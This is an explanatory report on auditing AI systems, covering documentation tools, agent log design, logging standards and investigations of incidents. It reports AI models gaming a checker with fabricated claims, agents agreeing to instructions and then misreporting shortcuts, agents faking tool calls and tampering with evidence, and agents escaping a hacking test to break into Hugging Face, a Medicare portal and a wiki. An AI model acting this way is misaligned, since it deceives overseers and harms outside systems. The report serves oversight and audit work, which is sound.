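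Three of the eight participants with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and no one without it did. This is weak evidence that the prompts work. If DocML made no difference, there would still be a one in ten chance that all three were in that group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until near the end.

The prompts didn't help participants find errors. Those with DocML fixed 9 of their 24 planted errors, and those without it fixed 10 of 24. Together they left 29 of 48 in place, even though they had both the code and the card. An auditor would have more time and would expect mistakes, but would also have many more pages to read and often no code.

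DocML kept documents consistent. Six of the eight participants without it corrected the card but usually left the notebook's own notes unchanged, so the two disagreed. DocML avoids this by storing the card's text in the notebook. An auditor therefore learns little from finding that the two agree, because they are the same text. DocML's links from sections of the card to the relevant code are more useful because they make claims quicker to check.

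### Scoring documents against the law

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to compare each section of a model card with the articles of five policies, including the EU AI Act and California's privacy law. A full run takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

To test PASTA, the researchers paid three lawyers to rate 324 pairs, each consisting of a card section and a legal article. The lawyers scored each pair from 0 to 5 for how far the section departed from the article's requirements, which took them an average of 8.7 hours each. The researchers treated the median of the three scores as the right answer. PASTA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' and were within one point in 94% of cases.

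The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because many of the pairs involved little or no violation, and a program that always answered "0" would also be within one point on those. The correlation is more informative, but the lawyers agreed only moderately among themselves, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), which makes their consensus uncertain and hard for any tool to match.

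PASTA also tended to underrate severe violations slightly. For an auditor, this is more dangerous than overrating them, because a serious problem might drop down the list, though Yang and colleagues call it cautious. The test could not measure how often PASTA misses a problem completely, because the researchers used PASTA itself to choose the six sections with the highest violation scores from each card.

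In a separate study, 12 AI practitioners described their own systems in PASTA's format, which took an average of 28 minutes. They said they felt confident identifying risks from the resulting reports. But PASTA is meant for teams without legal expertise, so its users would have trouble noticing a wrong score.

The lawyers and the software were also judging only the text, so a false statement could score as well as a true one.

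### Answers written to please the checker

A language model that can compare a statement with the underlying work should be harder to fool. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. NeurIPS requires authors to answer 15 questions about their paper, such as whether it reports the computing resources used, and to justify each answer. Authors voluntarily made 234 submissions to an assistant based on GPT-4, which read each answer alongside the paper and rated it.

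The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. It had three attempts, with feedback from the assistant after each, and kept the version that scored best. They had the assistant score the original and rewritten justifications three times each. The rewritten ones scored higher on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the improvements were fabrications. GPT-4o described hardware that wasn't in the paper and made up a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant gave both full marks. The assistant could have caught the invented hardware by checking the paper, but it had no way to catch the made-up address because it couldn't open links.

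Real authors also tended to write more after getting feedback. Forty papers went through the assistant twice, and authors at least doubled the length of more than half of the justifications they changed. Ratings improved for 13% of the changed justifications and fell for 5%. Where authors changed neither the answer nor the justification, 19% of the ratings still changed, either because the paper had changed or because the model was inconsistent. An auditor who uses a language model this way should therefore run it more than once.

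Goldberg and colleagues built the assistant to help authors, not to police them, and over 70% of the 78 authors who answered a survey found it useful. Of 52 who commented on problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. Newer models may be harder to fool, but vendors can use newer models too. A vendor that could resubmit its technical file to an automated checker until it passed would have the same opportunity to fool the checker that GPT-4o had. The auditor can make this less useful by checking evidence outside the text, for example by opening the code or comparing the stated hardware with a log.

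### Evidence from the wrong case

Auditors may also want a language model to write the audit report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether such reports rely on the evidence they cite. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on what each of 60 passages from AI laws and policies required and of whom. It wrote ten reports per passage, each with different supporting evidence.

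Some of that evidence came from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, and included labels for concepts that seemed to be active, such as "transparency". In one condition, Yoo secretly replaced this internal evidence with evidence about a different passage. Five reviewers helped check 240 reports from four of the conditions against reference answers they had written beforehand. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where higher is better except in the last column.

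| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The model made about as many citations per report when given irrelevant evidence (9.65) as when given evidence from the right case (10.13). Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 still scored at least 4 for correctness, because the model could read the answer in the passage. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted many reports with irrelevant citations.

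The result could be worse in a real audit. When an auditor asks how a hiring tool ranks people over 50, no passage contains the answer, so a report that used another vendor's log could also reach the wrong conclusion.

Other models and other kinds of evidence may give better results, because Qwen 2.5 7B is far weaker than the best current models, and labels from inside a neural network are harder to match to a case than a log with a product's name on it. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. An audit firm could easily repeat the swap by giving its own model the right log, then a log from another client's system, and comparing the reports. If both reports are equally confident, the firm shouldn't trust the model's citations.

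### Documentation written by language models

Developers can also use language models to write their documentation. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried this on 48 popular models from Hugging Face. They first had a language model rearrange the existing cards under standard headings and told it to add nothing. They checked the results by hand and found that the typical card kept about 94% of its information, though the worst kept less than half.

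The model also invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 subsections (about 10%). It did so most often in the subsection on intended users and the section on ethics, with errors in 15 of the 48 cards for each. It lengthened lists of intended users, and for one DeepSeek model it added claims about safety practices that weren't in the developer's card. This is a problem for auditors, who read such documents largely to learn a system's purpose and what its developer considered. An invented safety practice is also harder to spot than an invented file size, because auditors may have nothing to compare it with.

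Next, the researchers removed the cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from each model's files and research papers, citing a source for every statement. The new cards described how the developer had prepared the evaluation data for 28 models, up from 12 in the original cards, but described the training datasets for only 31, down from 45.

A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the new cards and one to three faulty subsections in each of the rest. Toma and colleagues did not check the verdicts by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main jurors, so it was partly evaluating its own output. The jury could also miss errors that its members share, as could the automated scoring in the AI Transparency Atlas.

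Some errors came from the developers' own files. The generated card for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 listed 80 frequency channels for processing sound, which matches the paper, but the configuration file specifies 128. An auditor would want to know about that conflict, and the citation makes it easy to find.

Automatic drafting could give many models a consistent card that readers can check. It would probably help least where documentation is poorest. The 48 models already had cards of at least 1,000 words, and the generated cards drew more on the research papers than on any other kind of file.

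The harder problem for auditors is that a thorough model card is now weaker evidence that the developer thought about the model's users and failures. Such a card used to take days to write, but a developer can now get one in minutes without having thought about either.

In the earlier example with 1,000 providers, 95% of the 700 compliant providers and 80% of the 300 others had a complete file. Suppose language models raise those shares to 99% and 97%. Then 693 compliant and 291 non-compliant providers have complete files, and the chance that a provider with a complete file complies is about 70%, the same as for any provider before the auditor opens its file. Missing files also become less useful for choosing whom to investigate, because only 16 providers lack a complete file, down from 95.

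You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, make a similar argument about scientific papers. In their model, reviewers' scores depend partly on checking a paper and partly on how good it looks. The correlation between score and true quality is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where q is the weight given to checking, and r is the variance of the errors caused by judging on looks divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 4, the correlation is 0.71 when q is one half and 0.49 when q is one tenth. With full checking it is 1, however misleading appearances are.

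Authors in the model divide their effort between real work and polish. Polish brings a return of (1 − q)γ, where γ measures how well it works on reviewers who don't check. If that return is at least as high as the return on the first bit of real work, authors do best by doing no real work. Language models raise γ by making polish easier to produce.

This is theory, with no data from reviewers or auditors. The authors in the model also face no penalty for false claims, unlike providers under the AI Act. An auditor can also check the documentation against other evidence. If the hiring vendor's file gives a sensible reason for its choice of measure, the auditor can ask the person who signed the test report to explain it, then look for an email or a line of code that predates the file.

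## Designing agent and inference logs for later reconstruction

An auditor usually needs a log to find out what a system did at a particular time. An old email or line of code can show what the vendor knew when it built the system, but not what the system later did. Nobody can record a missing detail after the fact, so engineers should aim to log enough for a stranger to work out what happened without their help.

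### One model call

The simplest event to log is a single call to a model, known as an inference, such as a hiring tool asking a language model to score a CV. A stranger would need at least:

- the complete input, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages;
- the output, both as the model produced it and as the user saw it;
- the versions of the model and the prompt template;
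- the settings, such as the temperature and maximum output length;
- the time, with the time zone;
- the person or program that made the call;
- any human override, including who made it and what they changed.

The log has to record the input text that reached the model. If the software shortens long CVs, an auditor can't tell from a log containing only the original file that text was removed.

Model versions are easy to get wrong because developers often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version to use. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses separate fields for the model requested and the model used. In its example, a request for "claude-opus-4-8" went to a version dated 1 July 2026. An auditor who had only the general name might not notice that the version changed between two applicants.

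OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for generative AI that give such fields standard names, which makes logs from different products easier to compare. The conventions cover the requested model, the model that responded and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But they treat the full text of prompts and outputs as optional, so a log can follow the conventions without containing the CV.

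### An agent refunds the wrong customer

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a database search or a payment system. Its log also needs to record every tool call and result, the agent's permissions, the person who delegated the task, any sub-agents that did part of the work, and the changes the agent made in the outside world.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Anna Weber, customer C-204, asks for €180 back for a broken coffee machine. The agent refunds a different Anna Weber, customer C-240, and a week later C-204 complains that no money has arrived. A log with little detail might have three entries.

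| Time (UTC) | Thin log |
|---|---|
| 14:03:02 | Model call: success |
| 14:03:07 | Customer search: success |
| 14:06:41 | Refund: success |

All three entries are true, since each program carried out a request from another program. A fuller log of the same few minutes might look like this.

| Time (UTC) | Full log |
|---|---|
| 14:02:51 | Ticket 7731 arrives from C-204, Anna Weber, about order 5518; full message attached |
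| 14:03:02 | Support agent, version 8, starts on the ticket. Omar Haddad delegated the queue to it, with refunds up to €200 and human approval above €100 |
| 14:03:05 | Agent asks a search sub-agent to find "Anna Weber", without the order number |
| 14:03:07 | Sub-agent searches by name and gets two results, C-240 and C-204 |
| 14:03:08 | Sub-agent returns only C-240 |
| 14:03:11 | Agent requests a €180 refund to C-240; the payment tool waits for approval |
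| 14:06:40 | Julia Stein approves. Her screen displayed "Anna Weber, €180" |
| 14:06:41 | Payment service accepts refund R-9920 |
| 14:06:43 | C-240's refund balance changes from €0 to €180 |

To keep the table short, it leaves out the inputs, model versions and settings of each call, which the log would also contain.

| Question | Thin log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent issue a refund? | Yes | Yes, €180 |
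| Who received it? | Unknown | C-240 instead of C-204 |
| Where did the mistake start? | Unknown | The agent left out the order number, and the sub-agent dropped one of two matches |
| Did the agent have permission? | Unknown | Yes, the refund was under €200 and a person approved it |
| Could the approver have noticed? | Unknown | Not from the name and amount on her screen |
| Why did the sub-agent choose C-240? | Unknown | Unknown |

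The full log isn't enough to decide who is to blame. Julia Stein approved the refund, but whoever designed her screen gave her no way to tell the two customers apart. The log also doesn't prove that the money reached C-240's bank account. Proving that would require a record from the bank.

An investigator will often start with an outcome, such as a refund, and have to find the session that caused it. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, describe a design for recording this link, mainly for agents that write code. A signed statement lists the sessions that contributed to each code change, and each session's log can record which other session started it. A tool call gets one entry before it runs and another afterwards with the same identifier, so an auditor can spot a call that started but never finished. JFrog sells software of this kind, and the paper doesn't report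 how the design performs in use.

### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict about an agent. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν whether it complied with a rule, r who or what was responsible, and σ how well the record is protected. Each part depends on a different property of the system.

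| Property | Auditor's question | What it requires in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The refund call, with the amount and customer number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The handover to the sub-agent, the wait for approval, and any failed attempts |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent followed the rule? | An entry showing whether approval came before payment |
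| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from Omar Haddad through both agents to the payment, with Julia Stein's approval |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against someone later changing C-240 to C-204 |

Nian and colleagues measure the first property by coverage and fidelity, because a log can record an action without including useful detail. Suppose four actions in the refund case matter: the handover, the search, the approval and the refund. The thin log records only the search and the refund, so its coverage is 50%. If each action needs a time, a tool name, the arguments, the returned data and the acting account, the thin log has only the first two of these five details, so its fidelity is 40%.

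One missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. The shop requires human approval before any refund over €100. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from it whether any of these refunds complied, however many it records. Nian and colleagues therefore allow the answer to be yes, no or undecidable. They admit that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling the field required. But engineers can use it in practice by checking that the log has the fields needed for each of the company's rules.

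An empty approval field could mean that the approval never happened or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest logging explicit entries for the start and end of each phase. If the log recorded that the agent began waiting for approval at 14:03:11 and then made a payment, with no approval in between, that would be much better evidence of a breach than an empty field.

A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. The evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because a project can have a security hole and still keep good logs. The scanner also put only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier.

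The measurements of delay are more persuasive. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a developer would struggle to argue that checking and recording tool calls makes an agent too slow. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it mainly records which component made the call rather than the whole chain of delegation. In the refund case, an auditor might learn which agent requested the payment but not that Omar Haddad had given it the queue.

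Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents, but describe multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

Implicit execution tracing is a method for cases in which the logs are missing. It subtly adjusts the agents' choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. It matched between 82% and 87% of the tokens in a joint text to the agent that wrote them. With every agent's identity stripped out, its score for naming the right agent was only 22% to 24%, which is too low to assign responsibility. Even at its best, the method could identify only which agent wrote a sentence, so the shop could not use it to find out which customer got the money.

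### When a lawful log cannot support a finding

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy a legal duty to record events and still be useless for deciding a legal question. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person had authority to approve a payment, but not questions about patterns, such as whether a hiring tool is fair.

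A record can settle a legal question only if some procedure, applied to the record, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two situations would leave exactly the same record but have different right answers. The thin refund log would look identical whether the money went to C-204 or C-240, so no expert could determine from that log which one received it.

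According to Janssen, a record must connect the events to the legal category to avoid this, for instance by showing that a file contained protected personal data. It must also show the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at that moment or which document a message drew on.

Janssen gives the example of a bank with two agents. One can read confidential files about a planned takeover, and the other can send messages to the trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and the bank has broken the rules only if information from the files reached the message. A log that lists the read followed by the send does not show whether that happened.

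Under the EU AI Act, Article 12 requires a hiring tool to record events, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee it and override its output. Suppose the log shows that the tool ranked an applicant 85th at 09:14 and that the employer's software sent a rejection at 09:15. This log might satisfy Article 12, but it would not show whether a recruiter had the authority and the time to stop the rejection, so it could not support a finding that human oversight was possible for that applicant.

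Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular log format, or that a record with both features must be true. Someone could label an ordinary file as protected data or leave out an inconvenient entry.

I think the log doesn't need to contain everything, because an auditor can combine it with other records. For example, a staff rota and a list of permissions might establish who could have stopped the rejection. Janssen's criterion still applies if E includes all the records together. But this works only if the records share identifiers and the permissions list shows who had access on the day of the rejection, not just who has it now.

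Legal labels are also risky, because an engineer who tags data as "not protected" has made a legal judgement that may be wrong. It would be safer to log the facts behind the label, such as which fields the agent read, and let a lawyer classify the data later.

Janssen plans to test the criterion by giving the same cases to three panels of experts. The first will get only a plain action log, the second will also see how the events relate, and the third will get the log, the relations and the legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third, the criterion is false or trivial in that setting. There are no results yet, and Janssen wrote the report alone.

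### The two logging standards

Two draft standards specify what to record in more detail than the AI Act does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI systems in general. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of the European standard prEN 18229-1, connects logging to the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical detail.

The international draft lists three types of trigger for a log entry: events in operation, such as errors or user requests; findings by automated monitoring, such as signs of bias or attack; and actions by human overseers. An entry can include a time, a source, an event type code, the data itself, and a severity level. An annex gives an example of an information model, a structure for organising the logged data, but the annex is not binding, so companies can choose a different structure.

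The company decides which events are relevant based on their risk. In the technical documentation, it must explain its criteria, the accuracy of its timestamps, its storage and privacy constraints, and what the system does if the log's memory fills up. Auditors should ask for this explanation early. In the refund case, it might show that the company considered logging customer numbers and decided against it.

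The European draft defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen, such as an approval that is never given. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing why one applicant was ranked 85th.

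Its retention rule is more ambitious. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. That could help the rejected applicant who complained after nine months, when the six-month legal minimum for keeping logs had passed. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so she could argue that discrimination qualifies. The employer might reply that losing one job opportunity is not irreversible.

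Auditors should also check what a provider means by "integrity". The European draft defines it as "accuracy and completeness", which requires more than that nobody has altered the log.

Neither standard appears to be in force. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by early June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, while the European one was at enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment. It is unclear whether the international standard has since been published. The project page for *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026, but labels the European version a final draft. The European catalogue gives planned publication dates of May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and June 2027 for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970.

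A published standard creates a presumption that a provider complies with the AI Act only after the Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286, which covers quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17, but no comparable presumption covers its logs.

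### What agents say they did

An agent can usually produce a fluent account of its own work, and an auditor may be tempted to read that account instead of the log. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested how well such accounts match the recorded tool calls. In the main experiment, the user told an AI assistant to open each file individually, without using scripts or other agents.

None of the six models followed the instruction in any of 60 sessions under default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions, then took a shortcut each time, such as reading the files in one batch. When Shin removed the tools that allowed such shortcuts, compliance rose to about 75%. Compliance also varied by task, from 4% for masking personal data to 97% for keeping an audit trail. An auditor who asks an AI assistant to read a vendor's files one by one should therefore check the assistant's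 tool calls before signing anything that depends on that reading.

Shin also asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether the models had complied. The raters barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement) and recognised none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. This is good evidence that they couldn't pick out honest reports, but weaker evidence that false reports fooled them, because a rater who distrusted every session would also have recognised none of them.

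Shin supports the result with a theorem from information theory. If B is what the agent did, T is the text it wrote, and J is a reader's judgement based only on that text, then

I(B; J) ≤ I(B; T)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. A reader can't learn more about the agent's behaviour than the text contains. Shin concludes that nobody can detect the gap from text alone, which goes further than the inequality does, because it doesn't show that the text contains no information. If an agent mentions a typing error halfway through the 43rd file, that is some evidence that it read the file.

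The experiments involved 2,031 sessions, but one person designed them, and the models tested were from 2024 and 2025. Current models may behave differently, and the rates on these tasks are weak evidence of how often an agent would misreport a refund. The experiments are more useful as a reason to compare the two kinds of record than as an estimate of how often the records differ.

The same caution applies to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model generates this reasoning as text, the same way it generates its answer, so the reasoning can omit something that influenced the result or give a plausible reason that had no effect. Training can also reward reasoning that looks good to a reader, and some providers show users only a summary.

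A recorded action is stronger evidence than the model's explanation of it because the action can be checked against records kept outside the model. The payment service, for example, has its own record of whether it accepted a refund to C-240. Suppose the sub-agent wrote that it chose C-240 because the order number matched. The log shows that the sub-agent never received the order number, so that explanation can't be right.

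Written reasoning is still worth keeping. If an agent writes "this needs approval, so I will split it into two payments" and then makes two payments of €90, an auditor has good reason to investigate and can confirm the split from the payments. The log should label such text as the model's own statement and keep it separate from the recorded actions.

This separation works only if the agent can't write to the record of actions. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the entries and store them where the agent can't reach them.

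### The cost of a full log

Text logs take up relatively little storage, even when they preserve every model input. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls in a session, and each input contains everything so far plus another 5,000 tokens. The inputs total 1.05 million tokens, or about 4.2 megabytes at four bytes per token. A million such sessions would take up 4.2 terabytes. Most of that is repeated text, so a log that stores each new piece once, with enough information to rebuild every input, would need only about 0.4 terabytes. Images and video take up far more space, and a company also has to pay to search and protect the data.

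Personal data is a harder problem because a more complete log could do more damage if it leaked. The refund log contains two customers' details, a complaint and a record of how quickly Julia Stein approves payments. Staff may also reasonably object to being monitored. The international draft standard therefore allows companies to limit what they log or remove identifying details.

Removing details from a log can also remove the explanation for an error. If the shop replaced every name with a number, an auditor could still see that C-240 received C-204's money, but not that the two customers had the same name. It might be better to keep names in a separate store that only an investigator with a stated reason can open. The shop could also delete the text of routine tickets after a few months and keep the tool calls and approvals for longer. It would lose some detail about old cases but could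 still tell who received a refund and who approved it.

Full logs can also conflict with trade secrecy, because they may contain the vendor's prompts, its internal rules and information about its other clients. The vendor can let an auditor read the log on its premises, or black out the sensitive parts. Each redaction should be labeled with the kind of information removed, so that the auditor knows which questions they can no longer answer from the log.

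Often no single company has the whole log. When a shop uses an AI agent to issue a refund, the shop has the approval, the agent's vendor has the tool calls, the model provider may have the inputs and outputs, and the payment service has the transfer. Unless the companies agree in advance on a shared identifier for each task, an auditor may have to match their records by time, which is unreliable if the clocks differ or several refunds happen at once.

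### Why a rerun may come out differently

Kainan and Hershman point out that the same request can take a different path on the next run, so an auditor with a full log may still be unable to reproduce an agent's mistake by running it again. Models usually choose words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences between computers can change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different tool call. The provider may also have retired the model.

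The data the agent sees also changes. By the time of the audit, C-240's account already shows a refund of €180, which might make the agent less likely to issue one. A rerun with live tools could also send out a second refund. Feeding the agent the recorded tool results is safer, but this stops working if the agent makes a call that it didn't make the first time, because the log has no result for it.

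One rerun therefore reveals little, but many can show how often the mistake recurs. If the sub-agent returns only C-240 in 92 of 100 reruns with the same model, prompt and search results, the shop has a recurring fault and should look for other customers who share a name. If it happens in 3 of 100, the mistake was unusual. Neither result would change the finding that C-240 got the money, which both the log and the payment service's records show.

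## Incidents investigated from their records

In the refund example, an investigator could compare the agent's log with the payment service's records. Investigators of real incidents usually start with records held by the company they are investigating, and that company often decides which ones they see.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

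The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match is strong evidence because each company had collected its records without seeing the other's.

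OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. METR and Redwood each posted the report, so the two copies count as one source.

The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had set up for themselves. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

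Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

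The figure of 700 is less certain than the other two. Wijk and colleagues could search for the board's name and count the messages, but they relied on a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge from each transcript whether the agent had taken part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. During the analysis, it left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but most transcripts were too long to read.

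### Choosing and checking the transcripts

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Searching this way makes sense for reconstructing an attack, but it gives a poor estimate of how many agents joined. If an auditor found that 90% of those transcripts involved the attack, that figure would mostly reflect how OpenAI had searched.

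After the researchers pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board and fell within the agreed dates. These included many of the original 285. This selection rule is easier to state and repeat, but it would still miss an agent that communicated only in some other way.

To test whether their set of transcripts was complete, the researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and had a language model look for the transcript behind each one. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in another six. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over".

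Even when the researchers had the right agent, part of its transcript was often missing. They estimate that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

Auditors can use the same test whenever two records should overlap. An auditor of a hiring tool could draw 100 rejection emails and look for each applicant in the tool's log. But the test can't find events missing from both records. Some of OpenAI's agents also exchanged files through outside services, and the researchers could only estimate that these exchanges were a small share of the total.

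The transcripts also didn't give a time for each action, so the researchers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method by hiding known times and predicting them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. As a check, OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, but said it didn't have the time or computing power to do this for all of them. A timestamp on every entry would have avoided most of this work.

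The agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. The researchers' first search for deception missed the faked tool calls, but a later search found at least 96 transcripts or episodes with successful fakes. The fakes they found were all small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers saw no agent succeed in altering the message board or deleting past entries from a transcript, but they could not rule out that this had happened.

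Part of that doubt arises because OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it, which would have made it easier to change old messages. A copy saved on 13 July would have been better evidence.

### Questions outside the investigation

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company's safeguards and internal investigation had worked.

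These limits matter because OpenAI had already received warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of that system. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a new message board.

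Someone had therefore read the alert and traced it to the correct source. An auditor would want to know who decided to let the test continue, what they knew, and whether they had the authority to stop it. The public account of that decision comes from OpenAI, and the outside researchers had no mandate to check it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report. A private version contained over 100 direct extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they considered other companies' willingness to invite outsiders when making some editorial choices. They stand by their findings, but readers can't see how those choices changed the report.

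A fuller investigation would trace the behaviour to the model's training and test whether the planned fixes address its cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

Outside researchers discovered a separate episode without using OpenAI's records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. They used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that moderators had deleted. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

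According to Fortune (2026), the researchers also found that the posts stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, and inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. That inference is plausible, but a record of a visit can't show what the visitor understood or decided.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents the Australian government released.

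OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency running the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

OpenAI had records of the breach for up to 54 days before it recognised what they contained. Its security team then knew about the breach for another 29 days before the company emailed the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

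A more detailed log would not have shortened either part much, because somebody still had to read it, recognise a breach and have a duty to tell the agency. The portal stayed online with the same weakness until it closed 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found the weakness in that time could have used it.

Services Australia had server logs too, and its staff later reviewed them to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. But they hadn't noticed the breach in June, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

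Logs are worth keeping even if nobody reads them at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which it could not do if it had deleted the records after a few weeks. Reviewing everything late is expensive, however, and OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised processors.

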